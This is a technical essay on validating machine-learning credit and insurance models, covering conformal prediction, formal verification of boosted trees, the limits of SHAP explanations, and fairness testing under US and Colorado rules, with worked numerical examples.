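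Insurers usually need to predict an amount, so the set becomes an interval. If the score is the absolute error, the interval is the prediction plus or minus the cut-off. With a cut-off of $3,000, a predicted claim of $8,000 gets an interval from $5,000 to $11,000, but a predicted claim of $500 gets one from −$2,500 to $3,500. The guarantee holds for both, although the second interval includes negative amounts, which are impossible for a claim. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method.

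*Conformal prediction of future insurance claims in the regression problem* (2025) uses a score that produces intervals from zero to an upper limit given by an exact formula. According to *A new strategy for finite-sample valid prediction of future insurance claims* (2026), many conformal intervals are valid in theory but impossible to compute exactly, so users approximate them. A validator should therefore check whether the software computes the exact interval or an approximation. Higher coverage also requires more data. At 99.5%, the level in the EU's Solvency II capital rules for insurers, a split conformal interval has a finite upper limit only with at least 199 calibration claims.

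*Unveiling Nonlinear Dynamics in Catastrophe Bond Pricing* (2024) uses market data to put intervals around the predicted prices of bonds whose investors lose money after a disaster. It uses the jackknife+, which refits the model repeatedly, leaving out one case each time, so that no data has to be held out for calibration. In exchange, the assumption-free guarantee is weaker. Intervals built for 95% coverage are only guaranteed to reach 90% on average, though they usually do better.

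### Referring uncertain cases to a person

Lenders can use these sets to decide a case automatically when its set contains one outcome and to refer it to a loan officer when the set contains both or neither. Singh and colleagues tested this rule and found an average referral rate of 38.3%. At that rate, the lender would refer 38,300 of its 100,000 applications. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take almost 12,800 hours, the work of about eight full-time officers.

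Whether referral is worthwhile depends on the cost of a review. Suppose referring 38.3% of applications reduces the expected cost of wrong automatic decisions from $300 to $200, averaged over all applications. The lender then saves $100 per application and breaks even if each review costs $100/0.383, or about $261. This assumes that officers are always right. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, referral still saved money as long as reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time. Officers could easily be wrong more often than that on the referred applications, because these are hard for the model to classify and the officers may have little extra information.

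The 90% coverage doesn't hold for the automatic decisions alone either. The 38.3% of sets that go to an officer contain both outcomes, so they always include the true one. If 10% of all sets omit the true outcome, those errors must all be among the remaining 61.7%, and about one in six automatic decisions would be wrong. The lender may accept this because most of these errors are refusals of people who would have repaid, but the committee shouldn't approve the system in the belief that 90% of its automatic decisions are correct.

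The coverage guarantee also does not extend to the officer's decision. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) explains that coverage transfers to a decision only if the decision works for every outcome in the set. For example, if an insurer reserves enough money for the top of a 90% interval, the reserve will be sufficient at least 90% of the time. A loan officer who sees {repay, default} has to approve or decline the loan, and neither decision suits both outcomes.

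*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not well defined. In the lender's middle band, an applicant with a 2% risk and one with a 9% risk both get the set {repay, default}. A calibrated probability would give the officer more information, so the lender should probably use the set to choose which cases to refer to the officer, and then show the officer the probability.

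The experimental evidence is encouraging but comes from different tasks. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 600 paid participants gave 42,500 answers to classification questions. They were more accurate with conformal sets than with no help or with sets of a fixed size, but not consistently faster. A set helps partly by narrowing many options down to a few, but with only two outcomes it can only give a full answer or none. The sets also made people less accurate on groups for which the model performed particularly poorly.

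The lender would therefore need to test its officers as well as its model. It could record each officer's decision on referred cases and compare the default rate among the applicants they approve with the model's predictions. It would again have no outcomes for the applicants they turn down.

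## Proving how a model behaves, and what explanations can replace

A proof of how the model behaves, unlike a test-set bound, can cover every possible applicant, including those the lender has always rejected. It might show that an applicant's score never falls when income rises, that correcting a small mistake on the form doesn't reverse the decision, or that the predicted risk stays within set limits for certain applicants.

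### A reversal in two trees

Suppose a tiny model has two trees, and a higher score means a safer applicant. Tree 1 adds 2 points if income is at least 40,000. Tree 2 adds 1 point if the debt ratio (the share of income that goes on debt payments) is below 0.3 and income is below 50,000. Tree 1 has two end points, called leaves. Tree 2 has three, because it checks the debt ratio first and looks at income only if the ratio is low. That makes six combinations, but one is impossible because it needs an income that is both below 40,000 and at least 50,000. The other five cover every applicant:

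| Income | Debt ratio | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40,000 | 0.3 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40,000 or more | 0.3 or more | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Below 40,000 | Below 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 40,000 to 49,999 | Below 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 50,000 or more | Below 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

At a debt ratio of 0.2, an applicant's score drops from 3 to 2 when income rises above 50,000. Boosting could easily produce this drop if a few low-debt borrowers who earned just over 50,000 happened to default.

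A test set without such applicants would not reveal the problem. If they make up one in 1,000 applications, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Even a sample with many of them can fail to reveal it, because each person appears with only one income. The validator would have to change the income on an application and run the model again.

### Two routes to a proof

The developers can rule out reversals during training by using a monotonicity constraint. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compares three popular boosting libraries that offer this option. In the example, the software would not split Tree 2 at 50,000, because the side with higher incomes would get the lower score. It also limits the values of later leaves so that further splits can't undo the order. Tree 2 might then add 1 point whenever the debt ratio is below 0.3, and the applicant with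 a ratio of 0.2 would score 1, 3 and 3 as income rises.

A constraint applies to every model trained with it. A lender that retrains monthly can't prove a limit on the error of future versions without making assumptions, but it can use a constraint to guarantee that none of them will penalize a higher income.

The other route is to formally verify the finished model. A program called a solver turns each tree into nested if-then-else statements and looks for two applicants with the same debt ratio where the one with the higher income has the lower score. For the two trees, it might return incomes of 45,000 and 55,000 at a ratio of 0.2. If no such pair exists, the model is monotonic in income.

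Checking the trees one at a time is much faster, but it can flag a model that is monotonic. If Tree 1 added its 2 points at 50,000 instead of 40,000, a low-debt applicant would go from 1 point to 2 at that income. The whole model would be monotonic even though Tree 2 isn't. A validator who finds a non-monotonic tree therefore still has to check the sum of the trees.

Developers of a constrained model may still need the solver, because a constraint controls only the direction in which the output moves. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* tested the earthquake models described earlier against four rules, one of which was that a model should never predict sliding where groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. An ordinary boosted model broke all four rules. After the developer constrained three of its four inputs, it still broke three rules, including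 the groundwater rule. A different type of model with constraints on all four inputs broke only the groundwater rule, and did so narrowly, with a predicted probability of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003 metres. A lender would face the same problem with a rule such as "nobody with a recent bankruptcy gets a predicted risk below 2%".

Another rule covered sites with only weak shaking that were far from any riverbank or similar drop. The training data contained four such sites, none of which had slid, yet the solver quickly found a case where the model predicted sliding. A random test set would rarely include such a case.

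A solver's proof covers the solver's copy of the model, which may differ slightly from the one the lender runs. The earthquake study had to round its numbers to match the boosting software, and to add a constant that the software stores separately from the trees. A validator can confirm a reported violation by running the real model on it, but has no such simple check when the solver finds no violation.

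### How large a model can be

For a single tree, the check is easy. Each leaf corresponds to a box, meaning a range for every input, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, showed that the time needed to check one tree's robustness grows only in proportion to its size. With several trees, a combination of leaves is possible only if their boxes overlap. Chen and colleagues proved that an exact check of K trees with n leaves each and d inputs takes a number of steps on the order of

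> min{ nᴷ, (2Kn)ᵈ }.

If the lender's 300 trees have eight leaves each, the first expression is about 10²⁷¹. The second is 23 million for a model with two inputs, but more than 10⁷³ for one with 20. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every model. However, these figures are worst cases, and solvers can often discard most combinations early.

Some properties are hard to check even when each tree tests only one condition. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied whether changing one chosen input can ever flip a decision. They built a model in which each tree adds a different whole number if its condition is met. The chosen input can flip the decision only if some selection of those numbers adds up exactly to a target, and finding such a selection is known to be hard. Monotonicity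 is easy to check for the same kind of model, because the validator can add up the outputs of all the trees that use income and see whether the total ever falls as income rises.

In practice, the tools can handle models of the lender's size. Varshney and colleagues' program worked on models with up to 800 trees, each up to eight questions deep. Verification times in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds and grew exponentially with model size. Boosted models took about a tenth as long to verify as random forests, although the models also differed in tree depth and number of trees. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, describes a restricted class of boosted models whose robustness can always be checked in polynomial time. Developers who use this class can avoid the exponential worst case.

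Neural networks are no easier to check. Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking monotonicity is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exists. Checking robustness is equally hard. For networks with smooth S-shaped units, checking monotonicity is at least as hard and probably harder. Wurm therefore considers it reasonable to use networks that are monotonic by design.

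In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven programs that verify neural networks, but still called verification an open problem. Programs earned 10 points for each correct verdict and lost 150 for each wrong one. A validator who relies on such a program should check that it is reliable, as with any other model.

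A solver also gives impossible applicants the same weight as real ones, so it might report a reversal for a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. To address this, Varshney and colleagues steered the search towards combinations of inputs that are common in the training data and away from regions that contain no training data. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate the number of affected regions, with a stated error and confidence, instead of stopping at the first. They tested their program on models of 10 to 100 trees. But a region may contain thousands of real applicants or none, so the lender would still need to count how many of its 100,000 applications fall in each.

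### Decisions that survive small changes

No useful model can keep every decision the same when an applicant's details change slightly. If the lender approves scores of 2 or more, an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.35 gets a loan at an income of 40,000 but not at 39,999. Any cut-off leaves some people just below it. The validator can instead measure how many decisions a small change would reverse.

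For one applicant with record x, the smallest change that flips the decision f is

> r* = min ‖δ‖∞ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where δ lists the changes to the inputs and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of them, after putting the inputs on a common scale. If r* is more than 2%, no combination of errors of up to 2% in the inputs can change the decision. Exact values can take too long to compute, so Chen and colleagues developed a method that gives a guaranteed lower limit on r* and improves it the longer it runs. For a model of 200 trees that recognises handwritten digits, it took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with around 10 minutes for an exact method. At that speed, checking 10,000 applications would take 35 hours on one machine.

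The validator can combine these proofs with a test-set bound. If the proof succeeds for 9,700 of 10,000 randomly chosen applications, the exact binomial formula gives 95% confidence that the proof would fail for at most 3.3% of all such applications. The calculation doesn't require loan outcomes, so it can include applicants whom the lender rejected.

### What monotonicity costs on credit data

Koklev trained models with and without constraints on the same five public datasets, using the same range of settings for both. The table shows averages over the three libraries. AUC losses are relative, so a fall from 80 to 79.2 counts as 1%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a rise means worse predictions.

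| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs constrained | Loss of AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

The lender's dataset of 60,000 loans is between the Taiwanese data and Give Me Some Credit in size. A similar loss would lower the boosted model's AUC of 78 by 0.2 to 0.9 points, leaving most of its four-point lead over logistic regression. The Polish result, from a training set with only about 350 bankruptcies, is a reason to be wary of constraining most of the inputs when data are scarce. Koklev's confidence intervals come from resampling the test cases without retraining the models, so they leave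 out random variation from training.

Constraints reduced accuracy much more in the earthquake study, where the boosted model's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 69.3%. None of the 33 models in that study combined more than 80% accuracy with full compliance. A lender therefore has to measure the loss of accuracy on its own data.

### What the proof leaves out

Koklev measured how badly a monotonic model can predict by reversing the constraints, so that predicted risk had to fall where it should rise, and vice versa. On Give Me Some Credit, this reduced the AUC by 21.2%, even though a solver would have confirmed that the model obeyed the reversed constraints. The same proportional loss would take the lender's model from 78 to about 61.

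The direction of a constraint is therefore a judgement that the validator has to review. The direction is clear for missed payments but not for age, because the risk of default may fall in middle age and rise again later. Koklev recommends leaving inputs like age unconstrained.

The proof also compares applicants who differ in only one input, and such pairs may be unrealistic. If someone's income rises and their debt payments stay the same, their debt ratio falls. A proof about income alone holds the debt ratio fixed, so it covers only the case where debt payments rise in proportion to income. The lender can solve this by also requiring that the score never falls when the debt ratio falls, because the two guarantees together cover the realistic change.

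The proof depends only on the model, so a recession can't invalidate it. But a recession could make all the predicted risks far too low, even if the model still predicts lower risk for higher incomes.

### Explanations as a substitute

Many lenders rely on explanation tools instead of proofs. The best known is SHAP, which divides the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. Each input's share is the effect of changing it from its reference value to the applicant's, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be changed.

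In the two-tree example, an applicant who earns 55,000 and has a debt ratio of 0.2 scores 2, while a reference applicant who earns 30,000 and has a ratio of 0.5 scores 0. Changing the reference applicant's income first adds 2 points, and changing the ratio then adds nothing. Changing the ratio first adds 1 point, and changing income then adds another. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders, which gives 1.5 points for income and 0.5 for the debt ratio. In practice, the calculation uses many reference applicants.

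The result correctly divides the 2 points but is easy to misread. Income has a large positive contribution, yet the applicant would score 3 with an income of 45,000.

If a third tree is added that gives 2 points to anyone earning less than 35,000, scores stay the same for people who earn more than that, including this applicant. But the reference score rises to 2, and income's contribution to the applicant's score falls from 1.5 to −0.5. The contribution changes sign because the model now treats other people differently.

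Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this weakness is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the full difference from the reference, and linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of separate effects, each input's contribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP is both. Suppose a validator uses the contributions to decide which of two behaviours a model has near an applicant, such as a score that rises with income or one that falls. Then

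> specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when the first is present. Both are worst cases over all the models under consideration. A coin flip scores 50% on each, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem requires a rich class of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, and a reference group that includes people unlike the applicant. It doesn't directly cover boosted trees, whose outputs change in steps, but the third tree shows they can have the same weakness. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish whether SHAP works well on typical models.

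Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and compared the explanations for 20 examples with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on the tabular data. One of these was LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. The experiments didn't include boosted trees.

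The earthquake study found a similar problem in a boosted model. At one site with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the model broke the groundwater rule by predicting sliding with 91% probability. SHAP ranked groundwater as the least important of the four inputs, so an engineer reading the explanation would have seen a reasonable prediction based on the other three. SHAP was more useful for another fault. Earlier researchers had noticed in a SHAP plot of many sites that stronger shaking sometimes lowered the predicted risk, and the solver later confirmed it. Validators can therefore use explanations to find faults, but not to show that a model has none.

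### The case for explanations

The largest evaluation for lenders is more favourable. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports "cautious optimism" that such tools can help lenders. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology, applied tools from seven companies and several open-source tools to a range of credit models built for the study. It checked, among other things, whether different tools gave consistent answers about the same model. According to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a shorter paper from the same project, the study judged the tools on fidelity to the model, consistency and usability, against fair-lending rules and the requirement to give some applicants reasons for an adverse decision.

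These criteria suit the tasks that FinRegLab studied, but they don't test whether a tool can rule out a fault. A tool can correctly identify the inputs that matter most and still miss a reversal that affects one applicant in 1,000. Agreement between tools that use similar methods is also weak evidence that a model has no fault, because all of them could miss the same one.

Ye and Chen (2025) argue in *Unlocking the Black Box* that LIME and SHAP can make complex credit models explainable enough for regulators. Their case is reasonable if a reviewer mainly needs to understand which inputs drive a decision. The 2026 US guidance also accepts interpretability measures as evidence. A proof that the score never falls as income rises wouldn't tell an applicant why the lender refused them. But a reviewer who wants to know what the model would do if the applicant's income changed needs a method other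 than LIME or SHAP.

For that question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with changed inputs. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a model reacts to small changes in ten inputs, assuming a limit on how steeply its output can change. Trees make this much easier because their output changes only at set thresholds. If the lender's 300 trees use 400 different income thresholds, 401 runs show one applicant's score at every possible income. Repeating this for 10,000 applicants takes about four million runs, which an ordinary computer can manage. These runs would find every income reversal that affects those applicants, but they wouldn't prove that nobody else faces one.

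Explanations are also safer to use with a constrained model. If the score can never fall as income rises, a validator doesn't have to infer the direction of income's effect from SHAP and can use SHAP only to judge how much income mattered. The lender can also check the reasons it gives refused applicants. Before telling someone that a high debt ratio was the main reason, it can lower the ratio on the application, rerun the model and see whether the decision changes.

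## Turning ethics principles into fairness tests

A lender could prove that its model never penalizes a higher income and give every refused applicant an accurate reason, yet still refuse one ethnic group twice as often as another. The 2021 complaint about missing guarantees concerned problems like this. Kurshan and colleagues reported that even a limited set of ethics guidelines contained more than 60 principles. The five most common were transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The guidelines gave developers little help in applying these principles, such as how to decide when a gap between groups is large enough to be unfair.

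A team that adopts a fairness measure has to justify it to reviewers against all the viable alternatives, which gives teams a reason not to adopt one. According to Kurshan and colleagues, some teams therefore avoided ethics techniques unless a regulator clearly required them. They don't say how many teams did this, but the behaviour makes sense in firms where unclear criteria already prolong reviews.

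### More detailed rules in Singapore and Colorado

The Monetary Authority of Singapore published its FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) in 2018. Under one of them, AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage a person or group unless the firm can justify it. Veritas, an industry consortium led by the authority, turned the principles into a procedure and released free software for it in 2022. The firm writes down what its system is for and whom it could harm, checks the data and the model for bias, and measures the disadvantage to each group. It then justifies any personal attributes it uses and plans how to monitor the results. A committee that follows this procedure knows what to ask, but the firm still has to choose the fairness measure and decide how large a gap between groups to accept.

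Colorado has gone further for insurers with a 2021 law that prohibits them from using outside data, such as credit scores or shopping patterns, in ways that unfairly discriminate. The state's governance rule first covered life insurers. In August 2025 Colorado extended it to car and health insurers, which had to comply fully by 1 July 2026, according to the trade magazine Actuarial Review. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that these insurers must determine whether their use of such data and models unfairly discriminates by race, and remedy any discrimination that quantitative testing detects.

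The governance rule doesn't set a numerical limit. Colorado planned a separate testing rule for life insurers, which was still a draft when InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado gears up to add AI regulations for health insurance* described it. A 2023 version would have required insurers to infer each applicant's race, compare other groups' approval rates with those of white applicants, and investigate any statistically significant gap of five percentage points or more. A limit like that is close to what the 2021 paper found missing, because a committee can tell whether a model meets it.

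### Three measures that conflict

Suppose the lender refuses every applicant whom its model flags as a likely defaulter. Let Ŷ = 1 if the model flags an applicant, Y = 1 if the applicant would default, and G be the applicant's group. Demographic parity means that the lender refuses the same share of each group:

> P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).

Equalized odds means that the model makes errors at the same rates in each group. It wrongly flags the same share of those who would repay and misses the same share of those who would default:

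> P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Calibration within groups means that a predicted risk is equally accurate for everyone, so that 5% of applicants with a 5% prediction default in every group:

> P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, G = g) = p, for every group g and every prediction p.

The lender can check demographic parity as soon as it has made its decisions, if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. The other two measures require outcomes, which it doesn't have for the people it refused.

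If two groups default at different rates, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy all three. The reason is simple arithmetic. Let p now be a group's default rate, FNR the share of its defaulters whom the model misses (the false negative rate), and PPV the share of flagged applicants who would really default (the positive predictive value). In a group of N people, the model correctly flags N·p·(1 − FNR) defaulters. For each of these, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who would have repaid. Dividing their number by the N·(1 − p) people in the group who would repay gives the false positive rate:

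> FPR = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV) / PPV] · (1 − FNR).

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this formula in 2016 to study scores that predict whether offenders will commit new crimes. If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but p differs, FPR must differ unless the model never wrongly flags anyone or never flags a defaulter.

Take two groups of 10,000 applicants with default rates of 4% and 8%, and a model with a PPV of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.5 in both:

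| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 400 | 800 |
| Flagged by the model | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged, would default | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged, would repay | 800 | 1,600 |
| Would repay in total | 9,600 | 9,200 |
| False positive rate | 8.3% | 17.4% |

A creditworthy applicant in group B is twice as likely to be refused as one in group A, although flagged applicants in both groups have the same 20% risk of default. The lender could lower group B's false positive rate to 8.3%. If the model still caught half of group B's defaulters at that rate, the group's PPV would have to rise to 34%, so its flagged applicants would be riskier than group A's. If the PPV stayed at 20%, the model could catch only 24% of group B's defaulters.

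A proof that these measures conflict doesn't settle which one the lender should give up. People who would repay have good reason to want equal false positive rates. Getting a loan also harms a borrower who can't afford it, which is an argument for calibrated predictions. Demographic parity appeals to those who think that past discrimination caused the difference in default rates. Kurshan and colleagues note that some scholars want a credit decision to be the same whatever group a person belongs to, while others want AI systems to compensate for existing inequalities. They also warn that compensation can backfire in the long run. This could happen, for example, if a lender relaxed its cut-off for a group, more of the group's members defaulted, and the defaults damaged their credit records for years.

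Legislators or supervisors should therefore choose the fairness measure. If they don't, the firm's board should. A validator can work out the disadvantages of each choice.

### How small groups blur the result

Suppose everyone agrees to compare approval rates, and the lender approves 60% of 2,000 applicants from one group and 50% of 200 from another. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.83. Lenders often judge this ratio by the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 for hiring, not credit. The rule treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group.

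The model appears to pass, but the smaller group has only 200 people. For approval rates r₁ and r₂ in samples of n₁ and n₂, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

> √[ (1 − r₁)/(n₁r₁) + (1 − r₂)/(n₂r₂) ].

Here it is 0.073, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio of about 0.72 to 0.96, so the true ratio could be on either side of the four-fifths line. The interval excludes 1, so the validator can be fairly confident that the groups' approval rates differ, but can't tell whether the difference is large enough to fail the four-fifths test. Under Colorado's 2023 draft, by contrast, the same results would have triggered an investigation, because the gap is ten percentage points and statistically significant.

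If the two approval rates stayed the same, the lender would need about 2,500 applicants from the smaller group, and ten times as many from the larger one, for the interval to exclude 0.80. With only 200 applicants from the smaller group, that group's approval rate would have to drop to about 40% for the whole interval to fall below 0.80. The committee should decide in advance whether to pass a model whose interval includes 0.80. Passing all such models will let through many unfair ones, while failing them all will reject many fair ones.

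Large samples cause a different problem, because even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 50,000 applicants in each group, approval rates of 60.0% and 58.5% differ by almost five standard errors, yet their ratio is 0.975. A committee that looked only at statistical significance would object to the model and might ignore a much larger gap in a small group. A useful test needs both a limit on the gap and a confidence level.

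Testing for equalized odds requires far more data. If the lender makes 100 loans in the smaller group and 8% default, it has only eight defaulters. If the model flagged four of them, the estimated false negative rate is 50%, with an exact 95% interval from 16% to 84%. The validator can't tell from this whether the model misses the same share of defaulters in both groups.

### When the lender doesn't know applicants' race

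US lenders often can't calculate these figures directly. Mortgage lenders have to collect applicants' race, but for most other consumer loans Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking. They can estimate it from surnames and addresses instead. The usual method assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. The probability that someone with surname s in neighbourhood z belongs to group g is then

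> P(g | s, z) ∝ P(g | s) · P(z | g).

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, so the odds that the applicant belongs to it are 0.4 to 0.6. If group B's members are three times as likely as others to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds become 2 to 1, or a 67% probability.

Many labels will be wrong, which distorts the comparison. Suppose the true approval rates are 60% for group A and 50% for group B, but 30% of the people labelled as group B belong to group A, and 3% of those labelled as group A belong to group B. If mislabelled people are approved at the same rate as the rest of their true group, the lender will measure approval rates of 59.7% for group A and 53% for group B. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's will then appear to be 0.89 instead of 0.83.

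The error can also make the gap look larger. The method relies on addresses, so the group A members it mislabels tend to live in the same neighbourhoods as group B. If these are poorer neighbourhoods and the lender approves only 40% of the mislabelled people, the measured ratio drops to about 0.79. A larger sample would narrow the interval around this ratio without correcting the error. The lender could check the size of the error on mortgage applications, where it has both the estimated and the recorded group, although mortgage applicants may differ from its other customers.

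The law adds to the uncertainty. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that writes Regulation B, revised the rule in 2026, several commenters asked it to confirm that lenders may still use such estimates to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on the grounds that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Regulation B does protect the results of some voluntary self-tests from use in lawsuits, but this protection has traditionally not covered statistical analysis of existing loan files. A lender that finds a large gap may therefore have created evidence against itself, which gives a cautious team another reason not to test.

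### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A gap in approval rates does not by itself show that a lender broke the law. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), US courts generally handle disparate-impact claims in three steps. A woman denied a loan would first have to show that the model approves fewer women than men. The lender could reply that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. She would then have to identify an alternative that serves the same need with a smaller gap. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) adds that this alternative can't be hypothetical, though what evidence is enough remains contested.

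Machine learning makes alternatives easier to find. Developers can often build many models with the same overall accuracy that approve different applicants, and some of these will have smaller gaps between groups. Lenders therefore have reason to search for them before a plaintiff does, and the validator has to judge when they have searched enough.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show that such an algorithm is hard even to define. Suppose a plaintiff proposes a rule that approves everybody who repaid in the lender's old data, and everybody who has applied since. The rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap between groups on the new applications, but it is useless for future applicants. Any definition based only on measured results allows such tricks. The researchers propose that an alternative should count only if people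 can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate in future and to have a significantly smaller gap. A court would have to judge what is reasonable, partly from the alternative's complexity.

A lender might choose at random between two models that look equally good during development, then learn from a year of applications that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues argue that this doesn't prove the lender did anything wrong, because the lender couldn't have known when it chose. But if the aim is to prevent future discrimination, the new data are a good reason to switch.

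A lender might defend itself by claiming that any reduction in the gap must reduce accuracy. Laufer and colleagues prove that this is true only for models that are already extremely accurate. They measure a model's usefulness by

> U = TPR − λ · FPR,

where TPR is here the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves, FPR the share of defaulters whom it approves, and λ the weight on approving defaulters. Suppose 80,000 applicants belong to a group in which 96% would repay, and 20,000 to a group in which 92% would. A perfect model would approve exactly those who repay, so U would be 1 and the gap four percentage points. To close the gap, the lender could refuse 3,200 good borrowers from the larger group. That is 3.4% of all good borrowers, so with λ = 1, U falls to 0.966. An alternative with no gap and at least equal usefulness therefore exists for any model with U up to 0.966. A credit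 model with an AUC of 78 typically reaches a U of only about 0.4.

This refutes the argument that no alternative model can exist, but it doesn't identify one. The calculation assumes that the lender knows in advance who will repay, and Laufer and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence that alternatives are easy to find.

They also studied whether a lender can show that its search is complete. Deciding whether any less discriminatory alternative exists is NP-complete, even if the lender knows the exact default risk of every type of applicant. The proof relies on the same adding-up puzzle that makes some properties of tree models hard to check. But a lender with that information can efficiently get as close as it wants to the smallest possible gap. If the law ignored trivial improvements, that lender could show that it had searched enough.

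Real lenders have only a sample, and no outcomes for the people they refused. Laufer and colleagues therefore also tested a simple search. They trained 100 models on random resamples of the training data, picked the one with the smallest gap on separate evaluation data, and measured its gap again on a test set. On a dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, this reduced the gap for random forests by about one percentage point compared with the average of the 100 models, and slightly improved their usefulness. For single decision trees, the gap fell by 4.5 points with no statistically significant loss of usefulness. For logistic regression, it fell by 1.7 points, but the model lost some usefulness.

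The search did not significantly reduce the gap on the small German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny. When the search used resampled random forests on that dataset, the chosen model had the smallest gap on the test set about 1% of the time, about as often as a model picked at random from 100 would. On the income data, it did so 37% of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues conclude that punishing lenders for considering and rejecting such models may be a bad idea.

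The lender's file could record how many models its developers compared, on what data, and how small an improvement the search could have detected. A validator can check all of this but can't use it to certify that no better model exists.

### Certifying that a model is fair

Once the lender has chosen a fairness measure, the validator can often bound it the same way as an error rate. Suppose the model approves 60% of 50,000 held-out applicants from one group and 50% of 5,000 from another. The one-sided 95% lower limit on the ratio of approval rates is 0.81, so the validator can certify that the model meets the four-fifths threshold for this population. The validator doesn't need loan outcomes, and the certificate covers people whom the lender used to refuse. However, it is valid only if the lender knows every applicant's group and the developers didn't use these applications to choose the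 model.

Developers can also build the test into training. *Seldonian algorithms* fit a candidate model on one part of the data, test it on another, and return it only if it meets a fairness limit with the required confidence. If that confidence is 95%, at most 5% of runs will return a model that violates the limit, but many runs will return no model when a group is small. For example, with 2,000 applicants in one group, 200 in the other, and a 60% approval rate in the larger group, the observed ratio of the smaller group's approval rate to the larger group's would have to be about 0.90 for the test to certify a ratio of at least 0.80.

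A solver can prove a different kind of fairness, in which changing a protected trait alone never changes the decision. For race this proof is usually pointless, because the model doesn't take race as an input and so passes automatically. The proof is more useful for age, because Regulation B lets statistical credit scores use age, but they can't treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably because of their age than the most favoured younger group. The lender could use the solver to search for an applicant aged 62 or over whose predicted risk would be lower at a younger age. If none exists, the lender has proved that the model meets something very close to the legal requirement for every possible applicant.

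Such proofs don't prevent a model from using other inputs as stand-ins for a protected trait. Kurshan and colleagues report that financial technology firms have used typing speed, social media profiles and activity-tracker data in lending decisions, and that digital footprints can reveal age, race or gender. The solver could at least show how much a suspicious input can change a prediction. If changing the postcode never moves anyone's predicted risk by more than half a percentage point, postcode can have only a limited effect on the gap. Income could still cause a large gap, and the committee would have to decide whether that was justified.

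### US law after the 2025 order

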